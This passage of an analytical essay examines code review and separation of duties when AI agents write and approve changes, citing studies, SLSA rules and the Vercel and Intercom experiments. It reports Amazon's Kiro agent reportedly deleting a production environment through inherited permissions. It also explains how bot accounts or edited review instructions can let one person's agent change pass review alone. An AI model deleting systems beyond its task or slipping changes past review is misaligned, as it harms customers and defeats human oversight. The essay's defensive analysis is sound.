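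If Amazon had required senior engineers to sign off on junior engineers' AI-assisted changes, a second person could have been sanctioned for each change. That person might not have been able to explain the change, depending on how much of it they had time to read. The rule would also have relied on engineers to disclose that an AI had helped them, as the kernel's tag does.

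## Does review by a person still work when the author is an agent?

Hanna's colleague approved the rounding change without noticing that refunds still worked the old way. The fault was easy to miss because the change didn't touch the refund code. People miss such faults in each other's work too, so this one doesn't show that review fails for agents. Knowing what review achieved when people wrote the code helps in judging whether it does.

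### What people use review for

In *Expectations, Outcomes, and Challenges Of Modern Code Review*, Bacchelli and Bird (2013) studied review at Microsoft by observing and interviewing 17 employees, surveying 165 managers and 873 programmers, and sorting 570 review comments by subject. Among the programmers, 44% ranked finding defects as their first reason for reviewing, and 39% ranked improving the code first, for example by making it easier to read. But 29% of the comments suggested improvements and only 14% concerned defects, mostly small logic errors. Programmers also used reviews to learn from each other and keep up with the team's work.

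*Modern Code Review* (Sadowski, Söderberg and colleagues, 2018) draws on interviews with 12 Google employees, a survey of 44 engineers there about a change they had recently submitted, and logs of 9 million reviewed changes. One of Google's first employees had introduced review mainly to make developers write code that others could understand. Only 2 of the 44 engineers said that the comments on their change had found a bug, yet all 44 considered review at Google valuable.

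Google's engineers also saw review as gatekeeping. *Code Reviews at Google are lightweight and fast*, Greiler's summary of the study, explains that review stops a single developer from committing arbitrary code. Some Microsoft managers likewise wanted to make sure nobody could change the code secretly.

Review has at least four purposes: finding defects, sharing knowledge, keeping code readable and acting as a check on insiders. An agent author affects each differently.

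### What an agent author changes

**Finding defects** depends on understanding the change, and the Microsoft reviewers often walked over to the author's desk to ask about it. Hanna's colleague can still ask her what finance wanted, but if she didn't write the code, he has to ask the agent why the refunds stayed the same. The agent may give a plausible reason that had no influence on how it wrote the code, so he should test the answer against the code.

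Reviewers also lose some clues. An engineer in a hurry may leave misspelt names or stale comments, or skip the tests, any of which would prompt a colleague to look harder. Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Who Pays the Review Cost?*, point out that an agent's pull request can have plausible code, a polished description and its own tests, and still leave the reviewer unsure about unusual cases. Tidy work, which used to be modest evidence that the author had taken care, is now much weaker evidence.

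**Sharing knowledge** becomes harder and more important. An engineer who writes a change already understands it, and review helps a second person understand it too. If Hanna didn't read the agent's code, her colleague may be the first person to understand it, and if he only skims it, nobody will. His job is also harder if he doesn't know the billing files. In the Microsoft survey, 91% of programmers said unfamiliar files took longer to review.

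Code review is partly meant to teach the author. At Google, developers in their first year typically received more than twice as many comments per change as longer-serving colleagues, probably in part because people learn the codebase. An agent corrected in one session generally won't have that correction in the next unless someone writes it down. An Anthropic guide recommends adding the correction to `CLAUDE.md`, the instruction file that Claude Code reads, the second time a review flags the same mistake. A written correction can reach every later session, so it can spread further than a conversation with one junior engineer, but it teaches junior engineers only if they read it.

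Keeping code readable is the purpose of review least affected when the author is an agent. A reviewer can judge whether a function has a sensible name without knowing who chose it, and agents can fix readability problems quickly. The reviewer still has to know the repository's conventions, which agents sometimes miss.

**Checking insiders** also works without the author's cooperation. But only 5 of the 570 Microsoft comments concerned security, so reviewers probably weren't catching many attacks. Much of the protection may have come from deterrence, which doesn't stop an agent that has misunderstood its task or is following malicious instructions hidden in a web page, so the reviewer has to notice the problem.

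### How people have reviewed agents' pull requests

Much of the evidence comes from AIDev, a public collection of AI agents' pull requests on GitHub. Researchers mostly use a subset of 33,596 pull requests from repositories with at least 100 stars. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) found no recorded review on 61% of these pull requests. Another 23% had reviews only from AI agents, and 16% showed some human participation.

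These numbers may understate human review, because people may have read many of the changes without leaving a comment. In repositories that had pull requests from both agents and humans, people visibly took part in reviewing similar shares of each, 30.1% of agents' and 30.8% of humans'. However, about 26% of people's comments on agents' work were instructions to an AI tool, such as telling it to fix a failing test, compared with under 2% on human work. A comment count therefore overstates how much people evaluated the agents' code.

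Peralta, Hoshi and colleagues (2026), in *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?*, examined what happened before each decision. They started with 9,799 pull requests that had some human comment, of which maintainers had merged 63%, and inspected 717 by hand. Of the merged pull requests in that sample, 79% had no visible round of feedback and revision. In 15%, a reviewer either asked for changes that the agent then made or fixed the code personally. Only 36% of the rejections followed an evident failure by the agent, and a third had no visible reason.

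Overall figures for review depend heavily on the mix of agents. According to *Security in the Age of AI Teammates* (2026), OpenAI's Codex opened 21,799 of the 33,596 pull requests and Claude Code opened 459. Peralta and colleagues found no visible feedback loop in 165 of the 167 merged Codex pull requests they inspected, while reviewers had intervened in 29 of the 49 from Copilot. Codex works under the developer's account, so some developers may have corrected its work before opening the pull request. The AIDev dataset can't show whether they did, because it doesn't separate agents that acted alone from agents that a person was directing, as *When AI Teammates Meet Code Review* (2026) notes.

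Reviewers may become less careful with practice. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten agent pull requests, covering 11,429 reviews over about seven months. Approvals rose from 30.1% of reviews in the earlier half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the later half, and most of the other reviews were comments or requests for changes. Between the first and last tenths of each person's reviews, approvals rose from 27.9% to 42.4%, and comments on specific lines fell by 22%. The median wait for a review grew from 3.9 to 13.5 hours.

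General leniency doesn't explain this, because approval of human changes in the same repositories fell over the same months. Yu and colleagues think reviewers were probably getting used to approving. But they didn't measure code quality, and better code also gives a reviewer less to comment on. The results also fit a reasonable growth of trust in agents that were improving during 2025.

*Same Scrutiny, More Time* (Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues, 2026) tested whether reviewers treat code differently when it is labelled as AI-generated. The researchers asked 32 practitioners to review four short Python files while a device tracked their eyes. People had written all the code, but some participants saw a passage labelled as AI-generated while others saw the same passage without the label. This separated the reviewers' behaviour from the quality of the code. Participants looked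 at labelled code for longer, by up to 60% for a complex passage, but they did not scan it in finer steps, which was the researchers' measure of thoroughness. One participant said that strangely complex code from a person probably had a reason behind it, whereas from an AI it just looked strange. That suspicion seems useful, but it only helps with code that looks odd.

Reviewing agents' changes can also take more rounds. Rahman and colleagues cite an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which people went through 11.8% more rounds on AI-generated code than on code written by people.

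None of these studies counted the defects that reviewers missed. Khojah and colleagues planted faults in their files but did not score whether anyone found them. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues found a higher rate of later fixes to agents' merged changes. This shows that faults get through review, but not whether reviewers were less careful or had more faults to find.

### What permission prompts can tell us about review

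A different kind of approval gives a better measure of missed problems. Claude Code can present a plan for the user to approve before it starts work, and in manual mode it also asks permission for individual actions, such as running a command. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users rejected 39% of plans but only 3% of permission requests. Anthropic published the figures to explain why it was replacing most permission requests with an automated check.

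The 3% rejection rate alone doesn't show that users were careless, because most commands are harmless. If one in a hundred is dangerous, a user who rejected only the dangerous ones would reject 1%. So Anthropic also ran a test with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through each session, Anthropic changed the text of one permission request to a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it, while the automated check blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers' rejection rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

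This is strong evidence that people stop reading requests that are nearly always fine, but weaker evidence about code review. The testers had less to lose because they were not working on their own projects, and each prompt interrupted something else they were doing. Hanna's colleague reviews code as a separate task, with the whole change in front of him. He could still stop reading carefully after approving fifty sound changes in a row, and the pattern that Yu and colleagues found may be the same effect developing more slowly.

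The 39% figure is encouraging because it suggests that people engage with a review when they can judge what they are shown. Hanna knows whether a plan matches what finance asked for, but she may not know whether a long shell command is safe. The figure doesn't mean that 39% of plans were bad, because rejecting a plan is an easy way to ask for a different one, and some users may have changed their minds on seeing the plan.

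### How many changes can a team read?

Before coding agents, the median developer at Google reviewed 4 changes a week and spent 2.6 hours doing so, or about 39 minutes per change. This estimate is crude because it divides one median by another. The median change was only 24 lines.

Suppose the billing team has eight engineers who each write 3 changes a week, the median at Google, and one colleague reviews each change. If each engineer spends 2.6 hours a week reviewing, the team has 20.8 hours of review time a week. The table shows what happens as agents raise the number of changes.

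| Changes per week | Hours needed at 39 minutes each | Minutes available per change in 20.8 hours |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 24 | 15.6 | 52 |
| 30 | 19.5 | 42 |
| 100 | 65 | 12 |
| 200 | 130 | 6 |

The second row is a 25% increase. Anthropic reports that business users of its automated mode ship about 25% more pull requests, and this team could handle that increase. But those users already had a coding agent, so adopting one for the first time could have a larger effect.

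In the last row, each engineer's agents produce five changes every working day. Reviewing them all at the old pace would take each engineer over 16 hours a week. If the engineers also read their own agents' changes that carefully before passing them on, the team of eight would spend 260 of its 320 working hours a week reading changes. If the team keeps review to 20.8 hours a week, it can spend 6 minutes on every change, or spend the full 39 minutes on 32 changes and leave 168 unread.

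These numbers are based on an agent's change taking as long to review as a person's. Routine changes, such as updating a library, may take much less time. But at 200 changes a week, the team could keep up only if the time per change fell by more than 80%, so it would need to decide which changes to read carefully.

One response is to stop asking people to inspect code. *The End of Code Review* (2026) argues that agents, unlike human reviewers, can consider the whole file, the tests and the history together, and don't get tired. This is a good argument for using agents to find defects, especially ones like the refund fault, which lay outside the changed lines. It is less persuasive about shared knowledge, because a team could receive perfect automated reviews and still have nobody who understands its billing code.

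### Ways to make human review work better

**Limiting the size of changes** has good support from research on human authors. Studies that Sadowski and colleagues cite found that reviewers make fewer useful comments as changes get larger. An agent can easily split its work into small pieces, so a limit is easier to impose on an agent than on a busy engineer. But splitting doesn't reduce the total amount to read, and it can hide how the pieces fit together. A limit also wouldn't have helped with the rounding change, which was already small.

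**Reviewing the plan before the code** lets people focus on where they can contribute most. Hanna's colleague might well have spotted the problem in a plan that said "round the invoice total; leave refunds unchanged", since he wouldn't have had to find the refund code first. The code still has to be checked against the plan, and Anthropic's guide uses an automated reviewer for this. In its example, the plan required a web page to store claim data because an older system could handle only 50 requests a second, and the reviewer flagged code that fetched the data again every time the page redrew. This check doesn't catch mistakes in the plan itself, and every reviewer could easily miss the problem if the plan didn't mention refunds.

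**Supplying evidence with the change** can save the reviewer from having to reconstruct it. Rahman and colleagues surveyed 239 practitioners in 31 countries, who said their willingness to review an agent's change depended on a clear scope, a rationale grounded in the project, testing beyond the usual automated checks, and a person who would own the code after the merge. The researchers call the work that falls on reviewers when these are missing "reviewability debt". The survey did not test whether having them helps reviewers find faults.

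The kind of evidence a reviewer gets probably matters a lot. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) describes a controlled study that gave expert developers reviews written by a language model. The developers found more minor problems but no additional serious ones, and they saved no time. A written assessment can draw the reviewer's attention to whatever it mentions. Something the reviewer can run is more useful, such as a sample invoice with its total and refund, preferably one that a person chose, because an agent that left refunds out of the code may well leave them out of the tests.

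The original request is also worth including. In the eye-tracking experiment, the labels showed the prompt behind each passage, and 14 of the 32 participants used the prompt, either as a requirement to check the code against or to understand what the code was for. Hanna's colleague would have learned little about refunds from her one-line prompt, so he would have needed the finance ticket as well.

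Asking reviewers to state what they checked would make empty approvals harder. The web-hosting company Vercel found that over half of its human approvals carried no comment. A comment like "Looks good" adds almost nothing, but a reviewer who has to write "I charged and refunded a sample invoice and the amounts matched" must either run that check or lie. The statement would also give the company some evidence of whether anyone had examined the change, which it needs to hold people to account fairly.

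Reviewers could start pasting in the same sentence every time, or have an agent write it. Yu and colleagues suggest rotating reviewers and rechecking long runs of approvals. A company could also use the method from Anthropic's test by occasionally putting a change with a known fault into the queue, making sure it can't be merged, and counting how many reviewers catch it.

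## How many people stand behind a change that an agent proposed?

Hanna's colleague protects the company even if he rarely finds a bug. As long as the billing code can't change without his approval, Hanna can't add a rule that sends stray cents to her own bank account unless she deceives him or persuades him to help. Separation of duties exists to provide this protection, but it depends on counting people correctly, which is harder when some accounts on a pull request belong to agents.

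### Two keys, two people

*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) lists "separation of privilege" among eight principles for designing secure systems. A lock that needs two keys is safer than a lock that needs one, because different programs, organisations or individuals can hold the keys, so no single accident, deception or breach of trust is enough to open it. The paper's examples are bank safe-deposit boxes and nuclear weapons that fire only when two people give the command.

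David Clark and David Wilson took a similar idea from accounting in *A Comparison of Commercial and Military Computer Security Policies* (1987). When a company buys goods, one employee authorises the order, another records the delivery and a third authorises payment. An employee who did all three could pay an accomplice for goods that never arrived. Their basic rule for software was that nobody who can create or certify a procedure for changing the company's data may also run it on live data. They assumed that the people involved would not conspire, so the rule makes fraud harder but not impossible.

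Saltzer and Schroeder's principle allows a program to hold one of the keys, while Clark and Wilson's rule requires two people. This difference mattered less when programs followed fixed rules regardless of what users asked, but it matters a great deal if an agent that does what Hanna asks holds one of the keys.

For a software release, the exact property is that no single person can cause the change alone, even by using every account, password and agent under their control. Suppose the repository requires one account to propose a change and a different account to approve it. Let C(x) be the set of people who could, without help, make account x do what they want. The property holds only if, for every pair of accounts that the repository would accept,

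C(proposer) ∩ C(approver) = ∅

The test requires that nobody belong to both sets. Two engineers who guard their passwords pass, because each controls only one account. An agent's account is different because C(agent) contains everyone who can give the agent a task. If Hanna can give the agent a task and also approve the result, she is in both sets and can get a change approved without anyone else's consent.

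A change can pass the test without two people having understood it. According to its own threats chapter, the supply-chain framework SLSA doesn't address a reviewer who approves blindly or two people who collude.

### SLSA's two-party rule

SLSA's contributors could not agree on whether to include two-party review, so they put off the decision. They returned to it after concluding that it was the strongest control they had against many of the ways to tamper with source code. SLSA placed it at the highest source level because projects with a single maintainer would struggle to comply. The rule became part of version 1.2, which SLSA (2025) released that November.

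Two combinations of people satisfy the rule, as SLSA defines it:

- the uploader and a reviewer are two different trusted persons;
- two different reviewers are trusted persons, whoever uploaded the change.

The agreement has to cover the final version, so any changes made during the review need review too. A trusted person is a human whom the organisation has authorised to propose and approve changes, so an agent can't be one. If an agent submits the rounding change from its own account, two people must review it, but if it submits the same code from Hanna's account, Hanna counts as the uploader and only one colleague has to review it.

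SLSA has no separate role for a requester. Hanna could be one of the two reviewers of a change she asked an agent to make, which seems reasonable if her colleague is the other. Her request alone shouldn't count as agreement, because she made it before the code existed.

This rule has always been awkward to apply to automation. SLSA's earlier draft, *Source integrity threats*, required two-person review of all changes, "even changes authored by robots". A note in the draft said that this might not be practical and left open whether locked-down robot accounts should have an exception. SLSA version 1.2 allows an organisation to give a "trusted robot" a perpetual exception to a policy, such as permission to merge changes that two parties haven't reviewed. Its examples are bots that move code between repositories and Dependabot, a GitHub tool that updates the libraries a project uses.

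Version 1.2 is not entirely consistent about this. Its threats chapter recommends two-person review for robots' changes, "ignoring the robot", in case an attacker takes over the robot's account. It also recommends removing exceptions in general, and gives the example of a team that exempts documentation files from review, which lets an attacker submit a malicious program named `help.md`. An organisation that uses the robot exception therefore accepts a risk that the same specification warns about.

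### Could an agent be a trusted robot?

SLSA defines a trusted robot as automation that the organisation has authorised to act in explicitly defined contexts, and whose identity and codebase "cannot be unilaterally influenced".

An agent can meet the condition on identity if no individual holds the credentials for its account. A home-made bot doesn't meet it if the bot's access token is in Hanna's password manager, because she can act as the bot.

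The condition on the codebase is harder to apply. Hanna can't rewrite the program behind Copilot or the model it uses, so on a literal reading the agent passes. But the condition presumably exists to stop one person from deciding what the robot puts into the repository. Protecting Dependabot's program largely achieves that. The maintainer of a library could still publish a bad version for Dependabot to pick up, but nobody could get Dependabot to change how invoices are rounded. Hanna, however, can get an agent to write almost any change she can describe. She alone writes the prompt, which determines much of what a conventional robot's code would determine.

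Other people can steer the agent too, through the ticket, comments on the pull request and text in the repository. GitHub says Copilot responds only to comments from people with write access. This stops outsiders from steering it through comments, but each person with write access can still influence the agent on their own. A company could require two people to approve every edit to the agent's instruction files, but doing the same for every ticket and comment would be much more tedious.

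GitHub doesn't trust its own agents by default. GitHub's *Optionally skip approval for Copilot coding agent Actions workflows* (2026) explains that Copilot is treated like an outside contributor to an open-source project, so a person must approve its workflows before they run. A separate GitHub product, which runs agents inside Actions workflows, is stricter. GitHub's *Under the hood* (2026) describes its design, which assumes that an agent will try to read and change things it shouldn't. The product keeps secrets away from the agent, checks everything the agent tries to write and logs what it does.

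An agent could come much closer to SLSA's definition if the company reviewed its prompt and kept it unchanged, let it read only text that two people had approved, and limited it to one kind of change. A nightly job that copies new currency codes from an official list might qualify, although an ordinary script could probably do that. The agent that changed the rounding falls far short of the definition, because Hanna wrote its prompt herself and it could edit any file in the billing service.

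### Five ways to approve the rounding change

In each row below, the repository requires one approval from an account other than the proposer's. Hanna gives the agent its task in every row except the last, where the agent runs every night and makes the rounding change unprompted.

| Arrangement | Accounts on the record | People behind the change | Could one person do it alone? | Meets SLSA's two-party rule? |
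| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Agent on Hanna's account, colleague approves | Hanna, colleague | 2 | No | Yes |
| Agent on its own account, Hanna approves | Agent, Hanna | 1 | Yes | No |
| Agent on Hanna's account, bot approves | Hanna, bot | 1 | Yes | No |
| Agent on its own account, bot approves | Agent, bot | 1 | Yes | No |
| Scheduled agent, colleague approves | Agent, colleague | 1 | If the approver can steer the agent | No |

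Every row has two accounts, but only the top row has two people. In that row, Hanna decided to submit the change and her colleague agreed to it, so neither could have released it alone. If Hanna didn't read the code, a mistake is more likely to get through because only her colleague has examined it, but she still needed his consent.

When the agent has its own account and Hanna approves its change, the record looks like an ordinary review, with a proposer and a different approver, but Hanna controls both accounts. SLSA's threats chapter describes how a person who controls both a robot account and a personal account can defeat two-party review. It recommends keeping track of everyone who can both approve changes and control a privileged bot. A company can also bar bots from contributing or reviewing code, or require more human reviews when they do.

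A similar gap appears when a bot approves the change. GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026) announced a public preview, off by default, in which Copilot's approval can count towards the required number. Hanna then doesn't need another person's consent, and she can keep adjusting the change until the bot accepts it. The bot's review could still be useful, because it might notice the refund fault.

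If the agent has its own account as well, neither account on the record belongs to a person, and Hanna's request is the only human decision behind the change. GitHub (2026) announced in August that Copilot can already review pull requests from bots automatically, including those from its own cloud agent. If the agent runs on a schedule and nobody requested the change, there is no human decision behind it.

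For the scheduled agent with a human approver, the table counts only the approver. It leaves out the person who set up the schedule because that person agreed to have the billing code tidied every night, not to a new rounding rule. Whether the approver could cause the change alone depends on his influence over the agent. If he can edit its prompt, or leave a note in the code that it will follow, he can have it propose the change he wants and then approve it. Otherwise he can only accept or refuse what the agent proposes, which limits his power even though SLSA's rule isn't met.

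### GitHub's requester rule

When a developer asks Copilot's cloud agent to make a change, GitHub doesn't count that developer's approval of it. If the repository requires one approval, a colleague has to give it, so two people stand behind the change. If it requires two approvals, three people do.

This is a good rule, but it differs slightly from SLSA's. If only one approval is required, the colleague may be the only trusted person who has agreed to the final code, because Copilot uploaded it and Hanna only made the request. Hanna can fix this by reviewing the code too, though GitHub won't count her approval.

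GitHub can apply the rule because it records who gave Copilot the task. It has no such record when an agent runs on Hanna's computer and uses her login. In the simplest case this does little harm, because GitHub doesn't let authors approve their own pull requests, so her colleague still has to approve. Other combinations of agents and accounts cause more trouble.

Suppose the company has a shared account called `billing-bot`, and Hanna's local agent has the password. Hanna asks the agent for a change, the agent opens the pull request as `billing-bot`, and Hanna approves it as herself. GitHub records two different accounts and nothing that connects the bot's work with Hanna's request.

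An agent on the colleague's computer creates the same problem in reverse. If it can use his login, it could approve Hanna's pull request while he is at lunch. GitHub would record his approval, although only Hanna had decided anything.

Changes made by scheduled agents can also appear under a person's name. In a thread on Cursor's support forum, *Cursor automation create pr as "cursor" instead of as user*, a customer asked how to make a private automation open pull requests from their own GitHub account. According to the reply, the customer had to connect a personal GitHub login as well as install Cursor's app. If Hanna did this, a change that the agent made overnight would appear on GitHub as her work. Once a colleague approved it, two people would seem to stand behind the change, even if Hanna had never opened it.

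A reviewer can also become a requester. Hanna's colleague might notice the refund problem and write a comment asking Copilot to fix it, and by default Copilot adds the new code to the same pull request. He can then approve code he requested himself, and Hanna may never have seen it. GitHub's guidance states the requester rule for the person who asked for the pull request but doesn't extend it to a reviewer who asks for more code later. The company could have Hanna review the additions.

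### The AWS Cost Explorer incident

An agent that acts directly on production may not need approval from any account. This seems to have happened in December 2025, when Amazon's Kiro agent reportedly used its operator's permissions to delete an environment behind AWS Cost Explorer, without a second approval. GeekWire, citing the Financial Times, reports that a senior AWS employee said engineers had let the agent resolve issues without human intervention. The employee called the resulting outages "small but entirely foreseeable".

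Amazon blames the interruption on a misconfigured role (a faulty set of permissions) and says it received no customer inquiries about it. Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools* quotes the company as saying that the employee had "broader permissions than expected" and that the involvement of AI tools was a coincidence. Amazon also said that, by default, Kiro asks for authorisation before taking any action.

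The two sides also disagree about a second outage. The Financial Times reported that Amazon had acknowledged one that didn't affect a customer-facing AWS service. Amazon said it was "entirely false" that a second event had affected AWS, and a spokesperson later told GeekWire that the event had happened elsewhere in the company.

The disagreement about what caused the Cost Explorer interruption makes little difference to separation of duties, because on either account one person's access was enough to cause it. Kiro's requests for authorisation might have prevented a mistake, but they go to the person already operating the agent, so they wouldn't have involved anyone else.

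Amazon is right that an engineer with the same role could have caused the damage by hand. But an engineer may have an excessive permission for years without thinking of using it, while an agent looking for a way to finish its task may try whatever its role allows. Inherited permissions are therefore probably more dangerous with an agent than with the engineer alone.

Amazon's new safeguards include mandatory peer review for production access, which adds a second person. But if a colleague approves two hours of access and the agent then deletes an environment, the colleague has not agreed to the deletion. The protection is much stronger if the colleague has to approve the deletion itself.

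### How to get back to two people

Giving each agent its own account is a sensible first step. Saltzer and Schroeder defined a "principal" as the entity to which a system grants authority, and therefore the unit of accountability. An agent that uses Hanna's account isn't a separate principal, so the company can't give it less authority than Hanna or write rules that apply only to its work.

However, a separate account can weaken separation of duties if the company changes nothing else. While the agent used Hanna's account, GitHub prevented her from approving its pull requests. Once the agent has its own account, she can approve them unless something links them to her. The company therefore needs to add a requester rule like GitHub's or require two human approvals. It should also keep the agent's credentials away from anyone who can approve its work.

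The agent should then have fewer permissions than the person who operates it. Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of "least privilege" is that every program and user should have only the privileges needed for the job. For example, GitHub's advice to companies is that Copilot's cloud agent can't merge pull requests, even when the person who gave it the task can. For work on production, a company could let an agent read the billing server's logs and draft a repair, but leave installation to a deployment system that accepts only approved changes. At Amazon, a role that couldn't delete the environment would have prevented the reported deletion, whoever was at fault.

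Requiring approval from code owners keeps a bot from standing in for the human reviewer. Anthropic warns in its guide that requiring a certain number of approvals isn't enough, because GitHub can count a bot's. It recommends giving every path in the repository a code owner and making sure all the owners are people. If some files have no owner, a bot's approval may be enough to change them. Anthropic also recommends keeping code owners' credentials away from agents, which would stop an agent from approving changes under an owner's name.

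Requiring a code owner's approval guarantees only that one person stands behind a change, though. If Hanna owns the billing files and asks an agent with a home-made account to change them, she may be able to approve the changes herself. The company has to make sure that the owner who approves a change isn't the person who requested it.

When no person wrote or requested the change, two people should review it. SLSA's earlier draft had a simple version of this rule, which required one approval if a trusted person proposed the change and two otherwise. For the nightly billing agent, two engineers would have to read the new rounding rule before customers saw it.

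The main drawback of requiring two reviewers for each agent change is the time it takes. After reviewing its usual 24 changes, the billing team has 5.2 hours a week left for review. That allows eight more reviews at 39 minutes each, enough for four changes a week from the nightly agent. If the agent proposes more than four, the team has to find more time, limit the agent's output or decide which changes can safely go in with one reviewer.

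## What happened when companies let an AI approve changes?

Some companies have responded to the shortage of review time by letting an AI approve the changes that look safest, so that nobody but the author has to read them. Since 1 September 2026, GitHub teams with a paid Copilot plan have been able to count Copilot's approval towards the required number of approvals. Administrators can turn this on for an enterprise, an organisation or a single repository, and can limit it to certain file paths. Every Copilot review now includes an assessment of whether the pull request is ready to approve, even where Copilot approvals are turned off.

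Hanna's company could therefore let Copilot approve documentation and tests but not billing code. Path limits are useful but crude, because a path shows where a change is and not what it does. If the rounding function sat in a shared utilities folder, changing it could alter every invoice without touching the billing files.

Copilot also takes its review instructions from the branch under review, according to GitHub's documentation. This lets a team test new instructions before merging them, but it also lets the author of a pull request change the instructions Copilot uses to review that same request. A team that turns on Copilot approvals should probably leave the instruction files off the list of paths Copilot may approve.

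In a 6 November update, GitHub let users report approval assessments they disagreed with, but did not announce that approvals had left public preview (*Copilot code review*, 2026). Copilot still only comments by default.

Anthropic followed with a beta product on 23 November. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Ship* (2026) explains that Claude can approve routine changes if a policy file in the repository allows it. A policy could require two people for billing code and one for test data. The documentation, *Claude Approvals*, warns of several ways a change can get less review than intended. The author can count as one of the required people. If the policy requires nobody, a bot's pull request can merge without any person having looked at it. A rule that lets Claude approve also doesn't start a review, so Claude can approve a change that nothing has reviewed.

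Both products are too new to have much of a record. Most of the evidence comes from companies that built their own systems earlier.

### How Vercel chose which changes could skip review

Vercel ran its experiment on a repository that holds its marketing site, documentation, sign-up pages and dashboards, and receives over 400 pull requests a week. *58% of PRs in our largest monorepo merge without human review* (Phamous, Taylor and Dodds, 2026) describes how the experiment worked.

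A language model reads the title, description and code of each pull request and labels it HIGH or LOW risk. It must quote lines from the change and explain its reasoning before giving the label. HIGH covers authentication, payments, data integrity, security and infrastructure, while LOW covers things like styling, tests, documentation and features that are switched off. Two fixed rules override the model. A change to 100 or more files is always HIGH, and a person must always review files that have a code owner.

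Vercel tuned the model to err toward HIGH, since an unnecessary review does less harm than an unreviewed risk. Even so, the model labels only 92% of security changes and 93% of data-integrity changes HIGH. About 8 in 100 security changes could therefore skip review unless one of the fixed rules caught them. The rounding change should get a HIGH label because it affects payments.

Vercel introduced the system in three phases:

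1. The model labelled every pull request, but the labels had no effect. Vercel spent about three weeks adjusting the prompt until the labels were accurate enough.
2. The agent posted each label and its reasons as a comment, and engineers could mark a label as incorrect.
3. The agent began approving LOW changes, which could then merge without a human reviewer. HIGH changes still needed a person, and engineers could ask for a review of anything.

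Before starting, Vercel decided to stop if the repository's revert rate passed 5.1%, three times its usual 1.7%, if deployment rollbacks passed 7.2 a week, or if the team turned against the system. Setting limits in advance is good practice because it makes a bad result harder to explain away. But the revert limit was loose. If half of all changes skipped review, their revert rate could have risen from about 0.4% to about 7% before the overall rate reached 5.1%. Vercel also had a stricter threshold of 1% for the unreviewed changes.

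The company merged 671 low-risk changes without review and reverted none of them. It reverted 2 (0.39%) of the 513 low-risk changes that people reviewed. The average time to merge a pull request fell from 29 hours to 10.9 hours. One rollback followed an incident and undid a change to how the site redirected visitors. The model had labelled that change HIGH risk, so the system sent it to a reviewer, who approved it.

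That incident shows that a correct warning doesn't guarantee a careful review. People were handling all the changes labelled HIGH, so the incident isn't evidence that they are worse approvers than the agent.

### How much can 671 changes prove?

Suppose the unreviewed changes had the same underlying revert rate as the reviewed ones. The chance of seeing no reverts among 671 would be

(1 − 2/513)^671 ≈ 0.07

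or about 7%. This calculation treats 0.39% as the exact rate, although it comes from only two reverts. Another approach is to take the two reverts as given and ask how often both would fall in the reviewed group if review made no difference:

(513/1,184) × (512/1,183) ≈ 0.19

That would happen about 19% of the time, so the data show neither harm nor benefit from skipping review. Vercel calculated that the true revert rate for unreviewed changes could be as high as 0.6%, above the rate for reviewed ones.

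The two groups also differed from the start, because the reviews in what Vercel calls the control group were voluntary. An engineer is more likely to ask for a review when unsure about a change, so the reviewed changes may have been riskier. But 70% of the voluntary reviews had no comments, so some of those changes may have received little more scrutiny than the unreviewed ones.

Vercel could have avoided the first problem by choosing at random which low-risk changes to review. But it would have needed a much bigger experiment, with about 6,000 changes in each group, to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of the 0.39% rate. At 400 pull requests a week, that would have taken about seven months even if every change were low-risk.

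However, reverts of these changes were so rare that review can't have been preventing many of them, unless the engineers were very good at picking out the changes that needed review. A team that can't read every change therefore has good reason to start by letting an AI approve changes like these.

The headline figure of 58% of all changes skipping review also doesn't match the counts. If 671 of 1,184 low-risk changes skipped review, that is 57% of low-risk changes, so the share of all changes should be lower than 57%. The headline may cover a different period.

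Vercel also reported results for the changes that people still review. Reviewers' workload fell from 13 pull requests a week to just over 5, and large high-risk changes got their first review in 9 hours instead of 24.7. The rate at which reviews flagged security concerns rose from 6.3% to 27.2%. Phamous and colleagues attribute better reviews to the lighter workload. But the security figure comes from "stage 2", and if that means the second phase, nobody had started skipping reviews yet. In that case, the visible risk labels are a likelier explanation, and a company could get that benefit without letting an AI approve anything.

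### Why Intercom's tenfold gap is misleading

Intercom, which sells customer-service software, lets an AI approve over 19% of its pull requests with no human reviewer. Intercom's *AI is approving our pull requests* describes a reviewing agent that divides the work among several sub-agents. One judges the description of the problem, another checks that the code matches it, and others look for logical errors or safety problems. Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, uses a similar design, with up to seven specialised reviewers and a coordinating agent that removes duplicate findings and judges how serious the rest are.

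Intercom's agent also checks how a change affects other parts of the code. When the company tested it on old pull requests, it flagged a one-line change to some wording. The engineers thought the flag was a mistake until they found that the new text contradicted a validation rule elsewhere. An agent like this might well have caught the refund fault.

In a pilot of just over 100 pull requests, Intercom reverted none that the AI had approved. This is weak evidence, because even with an underlying revert rate of 0.53%, 100 changes would have no reverts about 59% of the time. In the first four weeks of the wider rollout, 497 changes went through that Claude had written and the AI system had approved.

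Intercom reported a revert rate of 0.53% for AI-written changes to backend code, which runs on the company's servers, and 5.39% for human-written ones. For frontend code, which runs in the user's browser, the rates were 0.22% and 2.00%. Intercom treats these figures as evidence that its approval system works, but they group changes by who wrote them, so they don't show whether AI-approved changes were reverted less often than human-approved ones.

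People probably approved most of the AI-written changes behind the low revert rate. Intercom says that agents drive more than 93% of its pull requests and that the AI approves about 19%. Even if agents wrote every change the AI approved, those would be only about a fifth of the agent-driven pull requests. This assumes that Intercom counts "agent-driven" and "AI-authored" changes in roughly the same way.

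The gap between agents and engineers may also come from the kind of work each does. Engineers can give an agent the small, clear tasks and keep the awkward ones, and more can go wrong in a larger change. Suppose Intercom reverts 0.2% of easy changes and 8% of hard ones, no matter who wrote them. The table uses invented numbers for 1,000 changes, 93% of them written by agents.

| Author | Easy changes | Hard changes | Expected reverts | Revert rate |
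| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
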